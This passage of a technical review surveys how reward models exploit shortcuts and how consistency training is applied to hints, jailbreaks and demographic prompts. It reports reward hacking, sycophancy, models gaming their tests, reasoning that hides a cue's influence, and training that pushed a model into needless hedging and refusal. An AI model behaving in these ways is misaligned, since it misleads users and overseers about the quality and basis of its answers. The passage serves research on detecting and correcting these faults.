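Reward models can also rely on less obvious cues. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes a reward model for a chatbot's suggested queries that favoured suggestions beginning with verbs such as "Make", "Use" and "Add". Replacing one of these verbs with a near-synonym could sharply lower the score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on.

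### Scoring a solution without its question

If a reward model judges how well a response answers a question, deleting the question should make its scores much less useful. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They used four reward models trained to predict whether a solution is correct, so the Bradley–Terry loss did not cause their results. They scored 32 solutions per problem, then deleted the question and scored the same solutions again. They also tried removing some of the solution's steps while keeping the question, swapping in the question from a different problem, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones.

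Deleting the question generally changed the scores least, and removing every step except the final answer changed them most. Xu and colleagues also had the reward models choose the best of several solutions. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over four test sets when choosing from eight solutions.

| Reward model | No selection | Question shown | Question deleted | Wrong question |
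|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| RLHFlow 8B, scores outcomes | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| RLHFlow 8B, scores steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The two RLHFlow models chose among solutions from a weaker policy, so selection could improve the results more. Without the question, the models still produced about three quarters of the improvement.

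Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent without really understanding the problem. The last column is hard to reconcile with the stronger forms of this claim. Three of the four models did no better than no selection when given the wrong question, so they were using the question when they had one. They may have reconstructed much of a missing question from the solution, which usually repeats the important numbers, as a careful teacher could.

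Deleting a question also differs from the counterfactual edits in earlier sections, because nobody knows what score a solution deserves without its question. Changing the numbers in the question is closer to those edits, since a correct solution then usually becomes wrong and its score should fall. Of the three changes to the question, this one affected the scores most, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues treat the score changes as a sign of dependence on surface consistency, but a reward model that judged correctness accurately would produce large changes too. They report only the size of each score change, so it is unclear how often the scores changed in the right direction.

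The Bradley–Terry loss is another reason reward models may neglect the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so training never compares how well one response answers different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note a related gap: adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The constant cancels in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, but it matters when people use the scores to pick training data from many prompts.

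They also tested newer reward models on HelpSteer, a set of general requests with human ratings, replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction. This lowered the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating from between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the model, to between −0.03 and 0.15. Responses to the same original prompt still tended to get similar scores, so something in the responses themselves, perhaps their topic or style, was affecting the scores in ways that had little to do with the human ratings.

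For general requests, the prompt seems to matter more than the mathematics results suggest. But the two studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues compared solutions to the same problem, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared averages across prompts.

### How would a developer know that a repair worked?

Developers usually test reward models on benchmarks of response pairs, where the score is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. A policy in training, however, writes new responses and moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, proved that a benchmark can give identical scores to a successful repair, a repair that merely shifts the policy to another cue, and one that overcorrects. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

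Lamparth also produced such a shift in practice. Adding a length penalty to GRPO shortened a policy's responses, as intended, but also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A benchmark result is therefore weak evidence that a repaired reward works until someone has trained a policy against it.

### DynaCF: less weight for fragile preferences

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) edits the preferred response in each training pair to change its presentation but not its content. Simple rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, or replace confident phrases with neutral ones. For mathematics and code, an edit must keep every number. The reward model then scores the edited response, and a large change in the margin between the pair's scores suggests that the preference depends on presentation.

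Let $m$ be the original margin and $m_k$ the margin after edit $k$ of $K$. The sensitivity of the pair and its weight in training are

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0], \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

The second term of $s$ penalizes edits that reverse the preference, with strength $\mu$. The trainer multiplies the pair's Bradley–Terry loss by $w$. If removing the headings lowers the margin from 1.5 to 1.1 and cutting repetition instead lowers it to 0.9, the average change is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much as usual.

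This formula measures the change in absolute terms. A pair whose margin falls from 10 to 9 after the edit loses only a tenth of its preference but gets the minimum weight of 0.1, while a pair whose margin falls from 0.3 to 0.1 loses two thirds and gets a weight of 0.8. The weights therefore depend on the size of the margins as well as on how much of the preference rests on presentation.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on human preferences. The table gives accuracy in percent. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model ranks responses by substance rather than style, and in its hard pairs the wrong response has the more appealing style.

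| Model | Training | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Bradley–Terry | 91.3 | 41.3 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| 4B | DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| 8B | Bradley–Terry | 90.3 | 49.8 | 72.2 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| 8B | DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 74.2 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

The gains are largest where style misleads, as expected if DynaCF weakens the shortcut. But on the hard pairs, the ordinary 4B model scored below the 50% expected from random choice, and DynaCF only raised it to 50%.

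Liu and colleagues got better results the more often they recalculated the weights. When they calculated them only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. Before training, the model has not yet learned which cues to use, so its sensitivity does little to predict the shortcuts it will develop.

They also tried training on the edited responses directly, requiring each one to score higher than the rejected response. This lowered RM-Bench accuracy from 73.1% to between 71.8% and 72.6%, whereas training on the altered inputs seemed to be the most useful part of CRPO. The rules may sometimes remove something useful from a response, which would make the edited version a poor training example but do less harm when it is used only as a test.

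Liu and colleagues put the overhead at 12% to 13%, but that figure compares arithmetic operations per hour. DynaCF also has to perform more operations, since it scores up to four edited responses per pair, or six for code, so training time probably rises by more than that.

DynaCF reports results only on reward-model benchmarks and trains no policy against its reward model. By Lamparth's argument, these results are compatible with a reward model that has switched from headings to some other cue that the editing rules don't change.

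### PRISM: a penalty for correlation with known cues

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, change the loss itself. Their method, PRISM, starts from a list of features that might serve as shortcuts. A program measures length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy, meaning how far a response flatters or agrees with the user. The loss for a batch of pairs is

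$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\sigma\bigl(m_i - \lambda_1 \mathcal{K}_i\bigr) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2, \qquad \mathcal{K}_i = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\Phi_j(y_i^+) - \Phi_j(y_i^-))^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

$\Phi_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\rho_j$ is its correlation with the reward across the batch, and $\alpha_j$ and $\omega_j$ are weights and widths. $\mathcal{K}_i$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar features and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting $\mathcal{K}_i$ slightly raises the margin required for pairs that the listed cues cannot explain, so those pairs have more influence on training.

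The theory behind $\mathcal{K}_i$ takes up much of the paper, but the term's effect must be small. $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1 during training, so the term can raise a pair's influence by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 10%. The correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

Like other regularizers of this kind, that penalty also counts against a good model if the feature really does correlate with quality, a weakness that Veitch and colleagues identified. For example, good responses may be longer on average because some questions need long answers. The features that Ye and colleagues extracted with GPT-4o even include helpfulness and creativity, so the penalty would apply to a reward model that correctly scored helpful responses higher, though it would be mild because $\lambda_2$ is also at most 0.1.

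On RewardBench, PRISM averaged 87.8% over four categories, compared with 84.7% for a Bradley–Terry model also built on Llama 3 8B. On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while an ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length. But PRISM got only 46.9% of the hard pairs right, which is still below chance. This may be because formatting was not on its list of features.

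Ye and colleagues tested the effect on policies in two ways. In the first, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the best, without training the policy. In the second, the reward model labelled pairs of responses for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy to make the preferred responses more likely. PRISM led to higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, than ordinary training or two earlier fixes, RRM and ODIN, and the responses were of moderate length.

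### RightDiff: rewarding the right reasons

Some reward models write out a comparison of two responses before naming the better one. Developers can train these models with GRPO, using the human preference as the correct answer. The reward model is then itself a policy trained with an outcome-only reward. Since there are only two possible verdicts, any cue that is right more than half the time can earn reward.

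*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) tries to prevent this by also rewarding the judge's reasons. The judge first lists the differences between the responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into criteria, applies them to both responses, and gives a verdict. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, supplied reference lists of differences and criteria. It wrote the criteria without seeing the responses, so it couldn't invent them to justify a choice it had already made. Chen and colleagues kept only the examples in which the larger model's verdict matched the dataset's label.

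During reinforcement learning, another model matches the judge's claims to the $K$ items on the reference list and gives each match a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \cdot R_{\text{align}}, \qquad R_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)\in\sigma^*} s_{ij},$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma^*$ is the best one-to-one matching. If the list has four items and the judge fully matches two and half-matches a third, a right verdict earns 0.625. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons. Only the first $K$ claims count, so the judge gains nothing by listing every difference it can find. Without this limit, it listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

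Chen and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter judge both ways to see what verdict-only training does. All figures are percentages. "Evidence recalled" is the share of the reference evidence the judge found on HelpSteer3 pairs, and "right for other reasons" is the rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Evidence recalled | Right for other reasons |
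|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Then verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
| Then RightDiff | 86.1 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the judge's verdicts slightly more accurate on HelpSteer3, but its stated reasons matched the reference less closely. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge had begun to guess from surface cues. But it may simply have written less, as the models of Sanyal and colleagues did when the reward didn't require written reasoning. The verdict-only judge listed about a fifth fewer differences (2.5 per pair instead of 3.2), and the evidence it recalled also fell by about a fifth. The drop in accuracy on RM-Bench is better evidence of a shortcut, because style is misleading on that test and accuracy rose on the other two.

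RightDiff's own scores for evidence are less informative, since training rewarded it for matching references of the same kind. "Right" also means right according to a Qwen model. If that model misses a difference that people care about, training doesn't reward the judge for mentioning it.

Chen and colleagues then used several reward models to label preference pairs and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those pairs with DPO. The table gives win rates in percent, and the last column adjusts for response length.

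| Source of preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| RubricRM | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| RightDiff 8B | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

RightDiff produced the best policy on every measure, but only by about a point. Chen and colleagues say it resists the length shortcut, but their figures support this only weakly. Its gain on AlpacaEval is 13.6 points before the adjustment for length and 6.3 after. The adjustment lowers the RightDiff policy's score by 4.6 points and the Skywork policy's by only 3.3. The researchers also didn't train a policy with the verdict-only judge, so the experiment can't show whether a judge with better reasons produces a better policy.

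Neither PRISM nor RightDiff has been tested with a policy that keeps generating new responses and learning from their scores, as in GRPO. DPO usually trains on responses collected in advance, so the policy has less chance to find responses that the reward model overrates. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) shows that the harder test is feasible. It separates features that should affect the reward from features such as length, and reports better policies after reinforcement learning. Lamparth's overconfident policy suggests that such tests should also measure accuracy and confidence, because a fix can work on the cue it targets and still make the policy worse.

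## How is consistency enforced when no single answer is right?

Suppose two people ask a model how to reach a long-term savings goal, and one mentions being black while the other mentions being white. Scoring each reply separately with a reward model doesn't show whether the two people got equally good advice. Neither does comparing the wording, because two replies can give the same advice in different words. The trainer therefore has to choose which property of the replies should match. Researchers have tried matching the full text, the model's internal activations, the frequency of a chosen behaviour and the average score from a reward model.

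### Copying the reply to a clean prompt

The oldest of these methods, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), uses supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions and recorded its reasoning and answers. They then added a hint to each question, for example that the user thinks the answer is B, and trained the model to reply as it had without the hint. The hint pointed to a random option, so it was sometimes right. BCT needs no correct answers, because the model's own earlier reply is the target.

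The researchers measured a hint's effect by counting how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. Training on hints reduced this effect from 23 percentage points to 3 on new datasets. It also reduced the effect of eight other biases, such as worked examples with wrong answers, from an average of 43 points to 27. A control model trained on its own replies to clean prompts reached 38, so the extra training alone accounted for about a third of that improvement. BCT did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases of the same question, which suggests that the model learned to discount certain cues rather than to answer consistently in general.

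*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied BCT to jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to keep the model from refusing, such as a role-playing scenario. The paper also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model so that its internal activations on the wrapped prompt resemble the original model's activations on the unwrapped one. ACT compares activations only on the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position was unstable.

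The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent. The last two columns use harmless requests that look harmful, so higher is better there.

| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

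BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this increase in refusals to how they selected the final model, and expect that adding ordinary examples of harmless requests would reduce it. ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally. Gemma 3 4B resisted a user's wrong suggestion 62.1% of the time before training, 73.3% after ACT and 74.0% after BCT. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) later extended the approach to other parts of the network, including the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

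### When the clean reply is wrong or missing

Both methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues ensured this by keeping only harmful requests that the model refused when no jailbreak was added. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) instead trained models to misbehave in a particular way, then applied consistency training and measured the change.

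In models trained to be sycophantic, ACT raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0, although BCT lowered it in 7 of 20 runs. In models trained to game their tests, ACT cut that behaviour by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that are stable across prompts and weakens others. They add that the sycophantic models' replies to clean prompts often already contained the fault. Their own example doesn't fit that explanation well, because its clean prompt is only a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no opinion to agree with. Across all their methods, sycophancy in Llama 3.1 rose a lot in base models and by close to zero in models with ordinary instruction training, so the danger may be greatest early in post-training.

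Sometimes no clean prompt exists. When a model judges which of two texts is better, their order affects its verdict, and every prompt has to put one of them first. Chua and colleagues found that BCT on hints barely changed this bias, which went from 51% before training to 49% after. A user's background can also show in small details throughout a conversation, and removing them all would change the request.

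### Matching how often a behaviour appears

Copying a whole reply also constrains the model far more than necessary. Even if a hint shouldn't change the answer, it may be fine for the model to mention it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore match only how often one chosen trait appears, such as picking the option that the hint suggests. They call this rate matching consistency training (RMCT).

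For each question, the model produces a set of rollouts with the hint and another set without it. Let $T_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ shows the trait and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts with the trait when the hint is present, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share when it is absent. Each rollout from the prompt with the hint earns

$$r_i = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - p).$$

Suppose the model picks the suggested option in 40% of rollouts with the hint and 5% without it, a gap of 0.35. A rollout that picks the suggested option gets a reward of −0.35 × (1 − 0.4) = −0.21, and one that picks another option gets −0.35 × (0 − 0.4) = +0.14. Training therefore makes the suggested option less common. If the hint had made the model less likely to pick that option, the gap would be negative and the signs would reverse. When the rates are equal, every reward is zero. The formula comes from minimizing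 the squared gap, $\tfrac{1}{2}(p-p_{\text{ref}})^2$, where $p$ is the rate with the hint and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the rate without it, which is held fixed.

This reward survives GRPO's normalization better than the video bonuses that Du and colleagues criticized, because it differs between rollouts for the same prompt. But the gap multiplies every reward, so dividing by the standard deviation removes the gap's size and keeps only its sign. With $p$ at 40%, a gap of 1 point gives the same advantages as a gap of 35. Imran and colleagues use 128 rollouts per prompt, which leaves a standard error of about 4 points in a rate of 40%. When the two rates are within a few points of each other, the direction of the update therefore depends largely on chance.

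The researchers used BCT and RMCT to train Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B with one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer that the user claims to have read somewhere. They tested the models with six kinds of cue on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than RMCT did. On the five other kinds, the two methods worked equally well for Llama. For GPT-OSS, RMCT reduced the average effect and BCT did not, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had planted in its earlier turn.

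BCT also made both models much less likely to mention the cue when it had apparently changed their answer, so their reasoning more often hid its influence. RMCT significantly reduced such mentions for the trained cue in GPT-OSS, but not for any untrained cue. The measurements are noisy because the researchers sampled one reply with the cue and one without, and a model's answer can change between samples by chance. The questions were also very hard for these models, which answered at most about a fifth correctly.

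RMCT used 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it needed 128 rollouts for each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 in total. RMCT doesn't need a clean prompt, so for the ordering bias, a trainer could measure how often the model prefers a given text in each order and pull both rates towards their average. If that average is wrong, the reward would hold both rates at the wrong level.

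### Four methods on the same data

A model can also match the two rates by ignoring the question. If it always answers D, it chooses any suggested option equally often with and without the hint. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same hints with BCT, ACT, RMCT and a method that matches attention patterns. RMCT partly had this effect on Gemma, which then answered D to 54% of questions without a hint. Much of Gemma's apparent resistance to untrained cues came from this preference. When Gupta and colleagues adjusted for it, RMCT was about as good as BCT on those cues for Gemma but kept a clear lead for Llama.

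All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, but they reduced how often the models followed correct hints by about as much. The clearest test used questions that a model got wrong without a hint. Before training, the models gave the suggested answer to these questions more than half the time, whether the hint was right or wrong. After training, they followed both kinds of hint far less often, and the two declines differed by at most 7 percentage points.

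Whether this is a fault depends on how informative the hint is. "I believe the answer is B" contains no argument, and a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for judging whether the hint is right. But real users are probably right more often than chance, so an uncertain model should give their suggestions some weight. In this training data the hint was wrong 80% of the time, and the objectives reward ignoring it altogether. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that depended on whether the hint was correct, but this mostly weakened the training's effect without making the models more selective.

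The effect of training also depended on where the hint appeared. Every training hint came before the question, and when the same hint came at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong hints. The effect of RMCT on Llama depended least on position.

### From one trait to a whole reply

Imran and colleagues extend their reward to traits with more than two categories by applying it to each category and adding the results. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closely related problem, in which the developer specifies how often each category should appear. Its simplest reward for a reply in category $z$ is $P^*(z) - P(z)$, where $P^*(z)$ is the category's target share and $P(z)$ is its share among the sampled replies. If 70% of replies are in English and the target is 20%, each English reply receives a reward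 of −0.5. When the target shares are the shares under the clean prompt, this reward equals the extended RMCT reward apart from a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested such rewards on mathematics problems that a model could solve in any of five languages. The model started with a nearly even mixture of languages, but training on correctness alone made it concentrate on Chinese for one set of problems and Spanish for another. When the target mixture was uneven, rewards based on other measures of distance, such as the KL divergence, brought the model closer to the target than rewards based on the simple difference.

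Replies can be classified by language or answer letter, but the quality of savings advice is harder to classify. As an alternative, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards similarity among replies to paraphrases of the same question, without using a reference answer. A language model judged 59.0% of the resulting answers correct, compared with 52.0% after training on word overlap with reference answers. On ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, the similarity-trained model scored lower, at 23.5% compared with 37.4%. Word overlap is a crude reward, so this comparison provides little evidence of how similarity would perform against a good check of correctness.

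Rewards for similarity can also be easy for a model to game. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes training a model on pairs of political prompts and rewarding it for treating both sides in the same tone. On its own, this reward pushed the model towards hedging and refusal, because two evasive replies are perfectly balanced. A reward for equal helpfulness instead led the model to argue uncritically for whatever position the prompt requested. The final method uses both rewards in the same run. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) also combines two rewards, one for informative replies and one for stability across prompts from male and female users. It measures stability by entropy, a statistic of how varied the text is, but two replies with equal entropy can still recommend different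 jobs.

### Should the reply depend on who is asking?

Demir and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and first had to decide which pairs should get equivalent replies. They drew their prompts from four public datasets, used one language model to write the two versions and another to check and label them, and followed a labelling policy developed with domain experts.

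| Label | What a good pair of replies looks like | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Same content and tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Content differs where the attribute matters | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

A pair is dependent if, for example, the attribute changes a medical risk or makes one version factually impossible. The agnostic label is meant for cases where reasonable people would disagree, but some of those cases still receive a different label. For example, Demir and colleagues treat the question about savings as invariant. One of their trained models told the black user, but not the white user, about financial workshops run by black-led institutions. Some users would welcome that suggestion and others would resent it. The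 researchers acknowledge that the labels involve contestable value judgments.

### Why plain GRPO leaves the difference in place

GRPO computes advantages separately for each prompt, so it never compares the replies to the two versions. Suppose four replies to one version score 6, 6, 8 and 8, and four replies to the other score 1, 1, 3 and 3. The advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1 for both versions. The second user gets much worse replies, but the update doesn't reflect that difference.

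The reward model can make the problem worse. As an earlier section explained, the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix a common scale for different prompts. Demir and colleagues tested the Skywork reward model by scoring identical replies under both versions of a prompt, using only replies with no gendered or racial terms to change. The table shows how much higher the scores were, on average, under the white or male version.

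| Comparison | All replies | Replies written for the white or male version | Replies written for the black or female version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.243 | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Gender | +0.236 | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The reward model favoured the white version in 69.0% of comparisons and the male version in 73.8%. An equal shift for every reply would cancel in GRPO, but the last two columns differ, which means a reply tends to score slightly better under the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender (half the difference between the columns). This bonus doesn't cancel, because some replies to a prompt suit the stated race or gender more than others do. GRPO can therefore reward the model for tailoring its replies to the group, even when both versions should get the same advice.

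### Four objectives for paired prompts

Demir and colleagues compared four ways to connect the two prompts during training. One of these, response matching, penalizes differences between the model's next-token probabilities for the two prompts. Like the penalty that Tang and colleagues used for prompt wording, it also discourages harmless differences, such as a change of pronoun.

The other three objectives compare scores. Reward symmetrization scores each reply under both prompts and averages the results. A program swaps the demographic words in a reply, for example "she" for "he", before it is scored under the other prompt. A reply that scores well only under its own prompt loses some credit, but averaging doesn't limit the gap between its two scores. For example, a reply that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, which beats a reply that scores 5 under both.

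Reward expectation matching tries to equalize the average scores. Let $\mu$ be the expected reward of replies to prompt $x$, and $\mu'$ the expected reward of replies to the other version, $x'$. The loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu-\mu')^2, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L} = (\mu-\mu')\nabla\mu - (\mu-\mu')\nabla\mu'.$$

If $\mu$ is larger, a step against this gradient lowers $\mu$ and raises $\mu'$. The trainer can change these averages only by changing the probabilities of individual replies. For a policy $\pi$ and a reply $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$,

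$$\nabla\mu = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

Substituting this into the first equation shows that each reply to $x$ should receive an extra reward of $-(\mu-\mu')\,r(x,y)$. The trainer has to estimate $\mu$ and $\mu'$ from the sampled replies. If a reply counted towards the estimate of its own group's mean, it would affect both the gap and its own reward, which would bias the update. Demir and colleagues therefore leave it out and use the mean of the others, $\bar r_{-i}$. They also subtract that mean from the reply's reward, which doesn't change the expected gradient. With $A_i$ as the ordinary GRPO advantage and $\alpha$ as the strength of the correction, the training reward is

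$$A_i - \alpha\,(\bar r_{-i} - \bar r')\,(r_i - \bar r_{-i}).$$

Suppose replies to $x$ score 0.5 higher on average than replies to $x'$, a particular reply to $x$ scores 1 above the mean of the others, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the value used in the experiments. The correction to that reply is −0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.05. A reply to $x'$ that scores 1 above its own group's mean gains 0.05. The formula is the same as in RMCT, except that it uses an average score instead of a rate and moves the averages for both prompts towards each other.

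The correction is almost proportional to the advantage it adjusts. If the rewards for $x$ have a standard deviation of 1, the advantage of the reply in the example falls from about +1 to about +0.95, and a reply that scores 1 below the mean goes from −1 to −0.95. At this strength, the objective slows learning by about 5% on the prompt with higher scores and speeds it up by about 5% on the other prompt. It barely changes which replies training favours, so it can narrow a difference in average score but can't target the tailored replies that may have caused it.

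It also inherits the reward model's bias. If the language model gave the same replies to both versions, the white or male version would still score about 0.24 higher, and training would push the model to reduce that gap by giving worse replies to that version.

The last objective, transformed reward expectation matching, fixes both problems by comparing scores under one prompt at a time. Under the female version of a prompt, for example, it compares replies written for the woman with replies written for the man, after the program has swapped the demographic words. It does the same under the male version. Let $\delta$ be the lead of the replies written for $x$ when the reward model scores both sets under $x$, and $\delta'$ the lead of the replies written for $x'$ when it scores both sets under $x'$. A reply to $x$ then earns

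$$A_i - \alpha\,\delta\,(r_i - \bar r_{-i}) + \alpha\,\delta'\,(r_i^{\tau} - \bar r_{-i}^{\tau}),$$

where $r_i^{\tau}$ is its score under $x'$ after the swap. If both leads are 0.5, a reply that scores 1 above the mean under its own prompt but only average under the other loses 0.05. A reply that scores 1 above the mean under both loses nothing, because the two corrections cancel. This objective therefore acts against tailoring and leaves general quality alone.

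### Results on free text and forced choices

The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 conversations that never mention people, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO on invariant pairs with each objective. Three language models judged the replies on whether the advice would stay the same for the other group, whether the reply assumed the same level of ability, whether its tone was neutral, and whether it avoided unrequested comments about race or gender.

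Plain GRPO improved the reward on prompts that don't mention people, but lowered the judges' scores on all four criteria. It also widened the gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The four new objectives reached a similar reward and got higher scores from the judges, with transformed reward expectation matching scoring highest. The differences still grew under all four objectives, but more slowly. Even with the best one, the reward model scored replies written for a given group 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than swapped ones at the end of training, compared with almost no difference at the start.

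Tests with fixed answers missed some of these failures. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, plain GRPO looked less biased than the starting model. Response matching did well on forced choices but much worse in free text. The model trained with it described ordinary duties when asked about the role of a male change-management executive, and added that gender doesn't matter. For a female executive, it made gender inclusion part of the job and claimed that women excel at it because they listen better and have more empathy. The average difference between the next-token distributions was only 0.007, where 0 means identical. Small differences can matter more in a long reply than in a forced choice, which depends on a single token, because one inserted phrase can change what comes after it.

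The judges' scores also have weaknesses. Each judge saw one reply and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other version, although the researchers had sampled real replies to both. The three judges gave identical ratings on 81% of invariant pairs, but most ratings were near the top of the scale, and agreement adjusted for chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Averages over many pairs are more reliable than individual ratings, provided the judges don't share a bias.

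Demir and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn when to adapt. They mixed dependent pairs and prompts that don't mention people into the training data, and applied the new objectives only to the invariant pairs. The judges' scores on dependent pairs fell under plain GRPO but stayed near their starting level under reward symmetrization and transformed reward expectation matching. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learns to distinguish the two kinds of request. However, the gap on the DiscrimEval benchmark grew as large as it did under plain GRPO, and the model trained with transformed reward expectation matching did worse than the plain GRPO model on benchmark questions where the right answer treats the groups differently.

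## Does a consistent answer show that the evidence was used?

A model can give correct and consistent answers while ignoring half of the relevant evidence. Suppose a boy and a cat stand in opposite halves of every photograph. A model could answer "Is the boy left of the cat?" by checking whether whichever is named first is in the left half. Mirroring the photograph moves the boy to the other half, so the answer correctly changes. Swapping the names in the original question makes the model check the cat's position instead, which also correctly changes the answer. The model passes both tests without comparing the two positions. Hiding the cat would reveal the shortcut, because the model would still answer the original question.

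The same model might compare the two positions in writing before it answers, and the comparison might have no effect on the answer. So three claims need separate tests. Altering the inputs shows whether the answer changes when it should. Removing the evidence shows whether the answer depends on it, and cutting the written reasoning short shows whether the answer depends on that reasoning.

### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

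Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and made it answer at once. They recorded $p_k$, the probability of the answer that the model had given after its full reasoning. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is the average distance between this probability and its final value:

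$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\bigl(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\bigr).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Each distribution has only two outcomes, this answer or any other. If the model assigns its answer the same probability before the reasoning as after it, CIR is zero.

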